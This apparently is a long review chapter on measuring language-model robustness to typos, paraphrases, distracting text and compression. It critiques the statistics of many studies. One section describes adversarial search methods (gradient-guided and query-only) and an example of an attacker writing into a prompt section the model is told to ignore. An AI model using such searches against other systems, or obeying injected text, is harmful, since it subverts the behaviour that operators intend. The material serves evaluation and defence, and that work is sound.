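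3. Check that the correct answer is unchanged. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts about which of two things to protect first. Two judges checked each rewrite against a list of details that had to survive, and the researchers dropped the 23 that failed. They also read 50 rewrites themselves and found no changes in meaning. The tested models' answers played no part in the selection, so the researchers could not favour rewrites that gave a particular result.

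4. Run every variant on every item, and give the reference and altered models exactly the same text. Repeat the unchanged prompt as well, to measure the noise floor.

5. Report the average accuracy over all variants, the accuracy on the worst one, and the spread between the best and the worst. The average estimates everyday performance only if the variants resemble what users write.

The worst variant's low score is partly due to chance. Suppose ten variants have no real effect, but accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The lowest of the ten will still be about 1.1 points below their average. Rerunning the worst variant on new questions shows how much of its drop is real. A deliberate search would probably find a worse variant than any of those tried.

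*perturber* (2026), a catalogue of perturbations, warns that paraphrasing can raise scores as well as lower them. A language model that rewrites a clumsy question may make it easier to answer. Testers should therefore count both gains and drops between wordings.

### Brittlebench

The broadest recent test is *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, October 2026), a project led by Meta. It applied 15 perturbations to six multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic. It tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Newer versions of both commercial models now exist, so the figures are for an earlier generation.

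The typo setting was severe, giving each word a 50% chance of a typo. Other word-level changes deleted common words such as "of", inserted runs of spaces, or split and merged words. Padding added five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases by changing the vocabulary, changing the sentence structure or rewriting the question freely.

The table gives each model's accuracy on the original prompts and how many points it lost on the worst variant in each family, averaged over the six benchmarks.

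| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
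| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level noise lowered every model's score by between 6 and 10 points, regardless of model size. Padding mostly hurt the open models, and paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5. The abstract's headline figure, a loss of about 21%, comes from one small model with quotation marks around its prompts. The averages are also rough because they cover only six benchmarks, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's word-level loss runs from 4 to 17 points.

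Perturbations can also compound. When Romanou and colleagues applied two perturbations to the same MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B lost up to about 45 points, and the loss depended on which one was applied first.

To check that the questions kept their meaning, they had GPT-5 examine 2,400 prompts with the four riskiest word-level changes. It found five in which the change had damaged information needed for the answer, for example by splitting the phrase "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs on 94% of it. But if GPT-5 also labelled nearly every prompt in that sample as undamaged, the experts must have labelled about 6% of them as damaged. Damage on that scale could explain part of a loss of 6 to 10 points.

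A single perturbation to the prompts also changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, including cases where only two neighbours with almost equal scores swapped places. The average rank correlation with the original order was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. For comparison, one swap of neighbours among six models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94. Quotation marks and line breaks had a larger effect, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63.

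### Item difficulty and prompt sensitivity

Brittlebench also splits the variation in a model's results into two parts. One part arises because some items are harder than others, and the other because the model answers the same item correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another.

| Item | Right answers | Share right, p | p × (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
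| C | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| D | 0 of 10 | 0.0 | 0 |

- Overall, 22 of the 40 answers are right, or 0.55. The total variance of right-or-wrong results is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475.
- The prompt part is the average of the last column, 0.40/4 = 0.10. Items A and D add nothing because their results never change.
- The item part is the variance of the four values of p, which is 0.1475. The two parts add up to the total.

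The brittleness score is the prompt part's share of the total, which here is 0.10/0.2475, or about 40%. Romanou and colleagues report scores of roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once, so any random variation counts as prompt sensitivity. They therefore call their estimate an upper bound. For example, the model might also answer item B correctly in eight of ten runs of the original prompt. The wording would then have no effect, but the item would still add 0.16 to the column. Repeating the unchanged prompt gives a rough correction. If ten repeats of each item had a within-item variance of 0.04, only 0.06 of the 0.10 would be due to wording, and the score would fall to 24%.

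The score can also be high when the results change on very few items. If a model always answers 96 of 100 items correctly and gets the other four right in half of their variants, the total variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 and the prompt part is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. The score is then 51%, even though the results on 96 items never change. The prompt part itself, 0.01, is a better guide to how much users would notice.

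### Why typos do so much damage

A typo usually breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared typos with filler words such as "um", which lengthen the prompt but leave the original words whole. They altered one letter in each affected word and used 1,000 questions per benchmark with three random seeds. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on school mathematics problems, which was 84.5% on clean prompts.

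| Words affected | Neighbouring key | Two letters swapped | Filler words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 83.6% |
| 10% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 46.1% | 33.8% | 84.2% |
| 30% | 19.1% | 16.3% | 84.0% |

Filler is harmless, so prompt length is not the main cause. Unfamiliar tokens don't fully explain the effect either. In a small test on Llama-3.3-70B, errors typical of scanned text broke up more words than swapped letters did, but they lowered accuracy on the same kind of problem only from 95% to 91%, while swaps lowered it to 79%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the pieces left by scanning errors are more familiar to the model.

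Some of the accuracy lost on mathematics problems comes from typos that change the question. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, for example, which can make the reference answer wrong. When a swap involved a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. Swaps therefore do harm even when they leave numbers intact, but testers who want to preserve meaning should protect numbers from typos.

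GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four benchmarks also fell when 10% of words contained wrong-key typos, from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it. Reasoning did not reduce the drop, but the evidence that it made the drop larger is weak because each benchmark had only 100 questions.

### Changing the words and changing the sentence structure

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues tested 23 models on two kinds of rewording in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (February 2026). For lexical changes, Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms. For syntactic changes, a grammar program found which transformations a sentence allowed, such as active to passive, and the same model applied one of them while keeping the same words.

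| Benchmark | Average loss, lexical | Average loss, syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (15,858 multiple-choice questions) | 7.7 points | 1.6 points |
| SQuAD (1,000 questions about a passage, scored by word overlap) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
| AMEGA (135 clinical questions, scored out of 50) | 1.3 marks | 0.5 marks |

Kostić and colleagues used three statistical methods, which answer different questions.

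- McNemar's test asks whether one model lost more answers than it gained. On MMLU, the lexical loss was significant at the 0.001 level for 22 of the 23 models. The exception was a tiny model that scored 13% to begin with. The benchmark is so large that even small losses are significant. A fall of 1.6 points means about 260 more answers lost than gained, far beyond chance if, say, 1,000 answers changed.
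- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test asks whether the changes lean in one direction across all 23 models. They did for both kinds of rewording on all three benchmarks.
- Kendall's τ compares two rankings by counting the pairs of models whose order is reversed. With 23 models there are 253 pairs. Lexical changes on MMLU gave a τ of 0.98, or about three reversed pairs. Syntactic changes on SQuAD and AMEGA gave 0.87, or about 16.

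Scores fell most on MMLU, yet its ranking of models was nearly the most stable, because most models lost similar amounts. The rankings on the other two benchmarks changed more, but those benchmarks have far fewer questions, so chance alone would reorder models with similar scores.

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on familiar words than on grammar. But their own example suggests that much of the MMLU loss may instead come from replacing technical terms. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. Rewording changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities", so the question no longer tests quite the same knowledge. They instructed the rewriting model to keep technical terms but report no separate check that it did. Syntactic changes keep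 the words, so they leave such names intact.

Brittlebench's results fit this explanation. Llama-3.3-70B lost 9.3 points on the reworded MMLU questions, but an average of only 0.8 points on Brittlebench's six benchmarks when GPT-4o reworded the questions. The comparison does not isolate the cause, because the benchmarks and the rewriting models differ, but a model that generally handled synonyms badly should have lost more than 0.8 points.

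The same problem may explain why larger models lost more on MMLU (the correlation between size and loss was 0.84). Removing the name of Maslow's theory can lower a model's score only if the model has learned that name. On the other two benchmarks, larger models lost less.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the marking

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much reported sensitivity comes from rigid marking. A program that expects "B" may reject "the second option", and a different prompt can make a model more likely to answer that way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They marked the same tasks both by conventional rules, such as comparing the probabilities of the listed options, and by asking Gemini 2.0 Flash whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

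The scoring method made a large difference on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under the conventional rules, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and may be a misprint for 1.7.) For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 under the rules to 0.92 with the judge. On a mathematics benchmark where the conventional program could recognise equivalent formulas, the two methods gave almost the same results, so the problem is crude rules rather than rule-based scoring in general.

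A judge can introduce errors, so Hua and colleagues had people mark 600 answers per benchmark, and the human verdicts closely matched the judge's. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that testers who use a judge also have to measure how sensitive it is to wording.

Even with careful human marking, results still vary with the template. Only 73% of questions had the same result under all 12 templates, and only 52% did on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These changes largely cancel out when results are averaged. The share of answers that changed can be much smaller than the 27% of questions that changed at least once. If each answer independently had a 2.6% chance of departing from the usual result, about 27% of questions would have at least one departure in 12 attempts.

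Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the answer format but not the content of the questions. Their result is therefore a strong objection to studies of formatting, but a weaker one to studies of typos or synonyms. Its relevance to the later studies depends on how each one scored its answers.

Brittlebench let the model write freely and then extracted the letter from a marked answer field, instead of comparing option probabilities, so a response without a readable field counted as wrong. Some of its results seem to reflect missing or unreadable fields. Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7% when the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks. Most of the questions have four or five options, so guessing would score well above that, and many responses probably contained no answer that the program could read. This is a problem for software that needs the field, but it doesn't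 mean that the model misunderstood the questions.

Claude Opus 4.5's results suggest that format explains part of the word-level loss as well. In the main test, typos, deleted words and runs of spaces lowered its score by 4.3, 4.6 and 6.5 points respectively. A separate analysis of the same three changes excluded questions where the program could not extract an answer, and the average loss was 2.8 points. That analysis also weighted the benchmarks differently, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to format. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the loss only slightly further, to 2.4 points.

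The objection applies less to Kostić and colleagues' MMLU result, because the expected answer format was the same before and after rewording. Their SQuAD scores allow a more direct test. Averaged over the 23 models, replacing words with synonyms lowered exact matches by 4.2 points, word overlap by 3.4 and a measure of similar meaning by 1.8. Scoring by meaning instead of exact match more than halved the loss but did not remove it, although similarity measures also tend to give wrong answers partial credit.

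HumanEval scores generated code by running it, not by matching its wording, but word-level changes to the prompts still cut Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9% in Brittlebench. The perturbation was at fault because it broke words in the partial program that each prompt contains. The models copied those broken words into their code, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) avoids this by putting typos only in the written description of the task.

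Brittlebench's mathematics results are doubtful for a different reason. Llama-3.3-70B solved 53.8% of the original school problems, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured 92% to 95% for the same model on samples of 100. Adding a persona or other context raised the Brittlebench score by 11.8 points. Since the Brittlebench score was about 40 points lower even before any perturbation, it probably reflects how the model presents its answers as well as whether it can solve the problems.

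### Open-ended generation

In *LANTERN* (September 2026), Kodavali and Singh tested 12 open models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights on multiple-choice questions and free generation. For free generation they used IFEval, a benchmark in which a program can check whether the model followed instructions, and reported an average loss of 2.85%. Models trained to follow instructions were more robust than base models, which lack that training.

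Kodavali and Singh's changes to IFEval altered the instructions themselves. A ban on commas in an itinerary became a ban on semicolons, a request for two answers became a request for four, and a requirement to write in all lowercase became one to write in all capitals. They adjusted the checking program to match, so the marking is fair, but the model is doing a different task. The 2.85% loss may reflect harder or less familiar instructions and is not evidence about rewording.

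Some of their multiple-choice changes have the same problem. Replacing the correct option with "None of these" lowered Phi-4's MMLU score from 76.9% to 33.8%. "None of these" becomes the correct answer, but to choose it the model has to reject every other option instead of recognising the right one.

LANTERN's typo results are more useful here because they include four base models and their instruction-tuned versions, so they test how fine-tuning affects robustness. The table shows MMLU accuracy on clean questions and on questions with typos in half the words.

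| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.6% → 44.6% | 56.9% → 52.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 61.8% → 58.3% | 50.2% → 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.4% → 57.7% | 68.0% → 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.1% → 52.7% | 59.6% → 53.9% |

Instruction tuning had no consistent effect on robustness to typos. The tuned version lost more points in two pairs and fewer in the other two. Results varied by up to about one point between random seeds, and only Gemma-7B, with losses of 3.4 and 6.6 points, showed a difference clearly larger than that.

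One of LANTERN's other comparisons seems to be faulty. The base Gemma-2-2B scored 7.4% on clean MMLU-Pro questions and 22.2% when a tenth of the words had typos. Kodavali and Singh describe the two Gemma-2-2B models as resilient. But typos are unlikely to triple a score, and 7.4% is below what guessing would achieve on questions with up to ten options, so the clean run probably used different settings or a broken marking rule.

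Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of free text in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. One model, Qwen-plus, answered 12,000 instructions in 11 wordings each, and a judge scored every answer from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also had more consistent scores. However, some versions added words such as "roughly" to make the request vaguer, and a vaguer request can deserve a different answer. The judge's own inconsistency also counts as sensitivity to wording unless the judge scores some answers repeatedly.

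A cleaner test of open-ended generation would keep each requirement fixed and change only the text around it. For the itinerary, one variant might misspell "planning" and another might rephrase the request, but both would leave the ban on commas unchanged. The original program could then check every answer for commas. Comparing the answers claim by claim would show whether the travel advice also changed by more than the noise floor.

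## Testing with inputs chosen to cause errors

Unlike a test with random typos or paraphrases, a worst-case test searches for the input that does the most harm within stated limits. Suppose that 1% of the permitted rewordings of a question make the model answer wrongly. A tester who tries one at random sees a failure 1% of the time, but a program that tries 200 independent rewordings has an 87% chance of finding at least one. The result depends heavily on the limits and on the effort, so the tester has to state both in a threat model, which covers:

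- what the searcher may change, such as the variable names in a program
- how much it may change, such as two words per prompt
- what it can see, which may be the model's weights (white-box access) or only its outputs (black-box access)
- what counts as success, and how many attempts it gets

In one example from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the model has to add two two-digit numbers. The attacker can write anything in a marked part of the prompt, which the model is instructed to ignore, but cannot change the addition problem. One of the attacker's goals is to make the model answer 42.

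### How a search finds failures

Gradient-guided search needs white-box access. For each token it may change, the program uses gradients to estimate how much replacing it with other tokens would raise the model's error. The estimates are inexact because one token cannot change gradually into another, so the program runs the model on the most promising replacements, keeps the one that raises the error most, and repeats the process.

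Query-only search needs only the model's outputs, preferably with their probabilities. The program changes a word, checks whether the probability of the correct answer has fallen, and builds on the changes that lower it most. This usually takes more runs of the model, but it works on models available only through a company's interface.

If a search fails, the tester knows only that this program found nothing in this number of attempts, so many studies also report the average number of queries.

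### Accuracy before and after an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of items that the model answers correctly before any change. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still answers correctly after the search has done its worst. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the search turned into wrong ones:

attack success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

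These figures can rank two models in opposite orders.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy under attack | 60% | 40% |
| Fall | 20 points | 10 points |
| Attack success rate | 25% | 20% |

Model A loses more accuracy, both in points and in proportion, but it still answers more items correctly under attack, so an operator choosing between the two would normally prefer it. The attack success rate is more useful for finding out whether an alteration made a model more fragile.

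In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added misleading text to 11 benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 70.6 to 45.6. Pro lost more than Flash in both points and percentage terms, but still scored higher. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored lower than Pro without the misleading text, at 72.0, but higher with it, at 50.2.

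A weak model can look robust because its accuracy is already low and cannot fall much further. *DAGGER* (2026) tests models on Bengali mathematics problems with distracting details. Llama 3 8B lost only 3.2 points on one set, which the paper attributes to the model's clean accuracy (its accuracy without the distracting details) of 26.4%. Dividing the drop by clean accuracy does not fully correct for this, because the few problems that a weak model solves are probably the easiest.

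### Whether compression makes a model more robust

Early work suggested that compression makes models easier to mislead. In *What do Compressed Large Language Models Forget?*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues found that compressed versions of models such as BERT did significantly worse than the originals on adversarial test sets, even though their accuracy on ordinary tests was similar. They tested pruning and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

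Fang, Ding and colleagues (June 2025) reported in *Smaller = Weaker?* that quantised models often withstood attacks better than their originals. They tested 12 models on writing short Python programs. The models had 350 million to 33 billion weights and came from the Llama, DeepSeek-Coder, CodeGen and StarCoder2 families. They quantised the models to 8 and 4 bits and changed the task descriptions in three ways: capitalising up to five letters, replacing some words with dictionary synonyms, and translating the text into German and back.

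The quantised model lost less accuracy in 65 of 126 comparisons (51.6%), the original lost less in 54 (42.9%), and seven were ties. If the 119 decided comparisons were coin tosses, a lead at least this large would occur either way about a third of the time. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because each benchmark appears twice with the same problems and only the tests of the finished programs differ. The paper's conclusion gives a higher figure, 59.72%, which matches the quantised model's 43 wins in 72 comparisons on the MBPP benchmark. On HumanEval, the other benchmark, it won 22 of 54. Small models more often did better after quantisation, while most of those above 7 billion weights did better before it.

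The three changes that Fang and colleagues call adversarial attacks are random or fixed perturbations. None was found by searching for inputs that cause errors, so the results are weak evidence about the worst case. Some also altered the task. In one example, back-translation turned a question about whether a tuple "has any none value" into one about whether it "has no value". The quantised model still wrote the intended program, apparently by relying on the example in the prompt.

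The study's robustness score divides the original model's fall in points by the quantised model's fall. It has the same weakness as the comparison of models A and B, and would rate B twice as robust as A. Lower clean accuracy probably has little effect on the score here, though, because 8-bit quantisation reduced clean accuracy by an average of only 0.36% and 4-bit by 1.19%. A larger problem is that the score is unstable when the falls are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so if the original model loses six and the quantised model loses one, the score is 6.

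Fang and colleagues also added random noise to the weights, and the quantised models usually tolerated more of it than the originals. But they added noise only to trainable parameters, and the software they used normally freezes quantised weights, so the quantised models may have received much less noise.

*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, November 2025) reported larger benefits from low-rank factorisation, which replaces each large weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones, keeping only its strongest directions. The table shows how many points of accuracy Qwen2.5-7B lost on an existing set of adversarial inputs. The percentages are the share of the matrices' total strength that the compressed versions kept.

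| Version | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.9 | 63.4 | 23.7 |
| 70% kept | 2.3 | 1.2 | 16.2 |
| 50% kept | 0.015 | 0.020 | 2.3 |

A fall of 0.015 points could mean that a model is almost perfectly robust or that it gives every item the same label. Asante and colleagues do not report clean accuracy on these tasks, so readers cannot tell which from the table. They do report it for a two-choice ethics task, where the same kind of compression cut Llama-2-13B's accuracy from 52.9% to 12.8%. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the compressed model's accuracy to 56.7%, compared with 63.1% for the original, so it had not lost the ability completely.

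Results for Llama-2-13B on the adversarial inputs were also more mixed. All nine compressed versions lost less than the original on duplicate questions, but six lost more on entailment. Asante and colleagues suggest that discarding weak directions makes the matrices less sensitive to small disturbances. Discarding a direction does remove any disturbance in it, but it also removes any useful information there.

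Their results for fine-tuned models also need caution, because a larger fall may reflect better performance on the original inputs. Training Llama-2-7B on mathematics raised its fall on sentiment from 0.14 to 34.5 points. The original model may have fallen so little because it could barely do the task, in which case fine-tuning gave it correct answers to lose. On duplicate questions, the same training reduced the fall from 9.9 points to 1.0.

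A third study, *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, August 2025), found that compression usually made models more vulnerable. Awal and colleagues fine-tuned three small code models to detect duplicated code, detect security flaws or summarise a program. They then attacked the models with four query-only searches that renamed variables and other identifiers, which leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. They ran every search separately on each model with the same settings, and attacked only items that the model had first answered correctly.

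The 8-bit quantised copies had a lower attack success rate than their originals in only 22% of 36 comparisons, pruned copies in 12% of 36, and distilled copies in none of eight. The methods sometimes differed greatly. In one search against duplicate detection, the success rate was 9.7% for the quantised copy, 16.8% for the pruned copy and 97.1% for the distilled copy.

Weaker performance on clean inputs cannot explain much of this, because the copies were within three points of their originals on both detection tasks. It may have affected the summarisation results, because an attack on that task succeeded if the summary's word-overlap score dropped to zero, and quantised CodeBERT started at 14.8, compared with 18.8 for the original. The count of wins does not show how much more vulnerable the copies were.

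Only one of the three 2025 studies, by Awal and colleagues, searched for failures in each model separately, and its results contradict the claim that compression helps. But its models are much smaller and older than current language models, and two of its three tasks require only a label. The effect of 4-bit quantisation on a large model's worst-case accuracy therefore remains uncertain.

### Transferred inputs and new searches

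Testers often save effort by searching for inputs that cause errors in the original model and then trying them on the compressed copy. These transferred inputs make the copy look more robust than it is. The search kept only inputs that make the original fail, so the copy cannot do worse than the original on them.

A search for inputs that cause errors tends to stop as soon as a wrong answer scores slightly higher than the right one. Quantisation rounds the model's weights, which shifts the scores slightly and can make the right answer score highest again. A new search on the quantised copy might find just as many failures with different inputs. Testers call a search adaptive if they design it for the model under test and run it on that model.

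Even more of these inputs stop causing errors when they are transferred between different models. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched for additions to mathematics problems that would mislead DeepSeek V3, which is cheaper to run than the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They found a misleading addition for 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 had first answered correctly. Only 114 of the 574 altered problems also led to wrong answers from R1. Human reviewers found that just 60% of the 114 kept the meaning of the original problem, and that R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves about 55 valid failures, or one in ten of the inputs that had worked on V3.

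A fair comparison of a reference model with its copy needs a separate search on each, with the same items, limits and number of attempts. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the tester can compare attack success on the 660 that both models answered correctly, because the 40 that only the reference got right and the 35 that only the copy got right are often close calls, which are easy to break. The tester can then try the inputs that caused errors in each model on the other to see how many failures they share.

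A search with the same settings may not be equally effective on the original model and its quantised copy. If the copy also rounds its activations, a tiny change to the input often leaves every rounded value the same. The calculated gradient is then zero and can't guide the search, even though larger changes could still cause errors. Query-only search doesn't use gradients, so the tester should run both types. The tester can also allow more edits and more attempts. If the success rate doesn't rise, the problem is probably in the search.

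*Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a search can also find inputs for which the same model gives different outputs at two precisions.

### Irrelevant sentences in reasoning problems

Adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem is a common way to test reasoning models, because it is easy to do and leaves the answer unchanged. Rajeev and colleagues added each of three general-purpose sentences from their search to 225 new mathematics problems. One sentence gave financial advice, one stated an unrelated fact, and one suggested a possible numerical answer.

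The paper's main result is that R1's error rate tripled, from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the higher figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three added sentences led to a wrong answer. A model that errs at random 1.5% of the time would make at least one error in three ordinary attempts 4.4% of the time, so the 4.5% should be compared with a baseline of three attempts. In the fairer comparison, which takes each sentence separately, the suggested number doubled the error rate, the advice multiplied it by 1.7, and the unrelated fact left it unchanged, although the abstract describes that fact as more than doubling the risk. With 225 problems, even a doubling from 1.5% means only three or four more errors per run.

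Models make more errors when a problem contains more distracting text. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Grok-3-Beta's accuracy on individual reasoning steps fell from 43% with one irrelevant statement to 19% with fifteen. Errors also increased faster on problems that needed more steps. In *DAGGER*, reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points. The most harmful distractors for models in general gave quantities for a related person or object, such as the number of apples a character's brother has when the question is only about the character.

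Lee and colleagues compared random documents, unrelated chat histories and misleading passages that a language model had written to resemble each question. They filtered out passages that might help solve the problem. Misleading passages usually did the most damage, but the effect varied greatly between models. On problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, the misleading passages lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.7% to 83.2%, gpt-oss-120b's from 93.0% to 90.0%, and DeepSeek R1's from 76.0% to 41.4%.

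The paper's largest fall, about 80%, comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and depends on the type of average. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which gives very low scores a large influence. This model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2% to 0.8%, and one score of 0.8 among 11 keeps the harmonic mean below 9, however high the others are. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

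Lee and colleagues gave every model the same distractor passages and did not search for the worst one for each. Other passages may therefore lower any of these models' scores further, including those that lost only a few points.

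## Modelling robustness and task performance together

A weak model can look robust because it has little accuracy to lose, as Llama 3 8B did in *DAGGER*. A very accurate model can look robust too, because it has few borderline answers for a typo to change. If testers report task performance and robustness separately, the robustness ranking may mostly reflect the models' starting scores.

### Four measures on one example

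Suppose three models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, once in the original wording and once with typos. Consistency here is the share of questions on which a model picks the same option both times.

| | Strong model | Middling model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98% | 70% | 28% |
| Accuracy under perturbation | 95% | 60% | 26% |
| Absolute drop | 3 points | 10 points | 2 points |
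| Relative drop | 3% | 14% | 7% |
| Consistency | 96% | 78% | 40% |

The weak model has the smallest absolute drop, and its relative drop is half the middling model's. But guessing would score 25%, so the weak model has lost two of the three percentage points it had above chance. This problem shows up in its low consistency.

The strong model looks stable on all these measures, but its errors have risen from 20 to 50. An operator who pays someone to correct each error would pay two and a half times as much.

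### Whether accuracy brings consistency with it

In the IBM-led study *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (February 2026), Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues argue that models become robust to rewording once they master a task, which would mean that robustness hardly needs measuring separately. They tested nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). They ran each example in 24 configurations, which combined two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings and two temperatures, and counted it as consistent only if all 24 outputs matched.

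Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and each extra point of accuracy was associated with 1.05 extra points of consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness comes mainly from competence at the task, and that researchers may be able to put less effort into measuring robustness.

High accuracy on an easy task could by itself make a model's answers consistent, so the study compared the results with a chance baseline. On IMDB, the models scored 95% to 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of reviews, compared with 33% to 54% under the baseline. The baseline treats every review as equally hard, so a model with 97% accuracy has a 97% chance of being right in each configuration and a 0.97²⁴, or 48%, chance of being right in all 24.

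Real reviews differ in difficulty, and the same 97% accuracy can go with very different levels of consistency.

| How the model reaches 97% on 100 reviews | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Each review has a 97% chance of a right answer | 48% |
| 90 are always right, and 10 are right 70% of the time | 90% |
| 97 are always right, and 3 are always wrong | 100% |

IMDB has only two labels, so a review that is always misclassified always gets the same label. The middle row falls within the range the study observed. Beating the baseline therefore shows that some reviews are harder than others, as in any dataset, and is not separate evidence of robustness.

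The regression also mostly compares easy datasets with hard ones, because average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA. An operator usually chooses between models for one task, where accuracy is a weaker guide to consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored within a point of each other, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of examples and the smaller one on 56%. Such gaps can occur even though the regression explains 92.4% of the variance. If consistency had a standard deviation of 30 points across all the results, the standard deviation around the regression line would still be about 8 points.

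The relationship can reverse for very weak models. The study also draws on ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. ToRR measures robustness by how little the score on each example varies, so a model that gets an example wrong every time counts as perfectly robust on it. On ToRR's financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, 4%, and the highest robustness, 63%.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also found that no single setting, such as the paraphrase or the number of worked examples, had more than a tiny effect on average accuracy. But many individual answers can change while the average stays the same, as when gains and drops between two models cancel out. Some of the inconsistency may come from random sampling rather than the prompts, because both temperatures were above zero.

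### Equal scores and unequal losses

Unlike the IBM-led study, *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) covered models that use tools. It tested ten models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents (banking, consulting and law) and 25 from Toolathlon (everyday software). Each perturbation removed information, added irrelevant information or made something incorrect in one of four places, which gave 12 kinds. The four places were the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work and the descriptions of the tools. The table shows six of the models on APEX-Agents.

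| Model | Clean score | Perturbed score | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% |

Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max had the same clean score, but Qwen's score fell almost three times as much. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score of all ten models and the largest relative drop. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant.

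The perturbations here are much harsher than those in the IBM-led study, so these results do not refute it. A wrong procedure or a missing figure changes the meaning of the input, although Xu and colleagues made sure that every task could still be solved, if necessary by asking the user for the missing information. The results show that a clean score is a poor substitute for a robustness test when an agent may receive faulty information.

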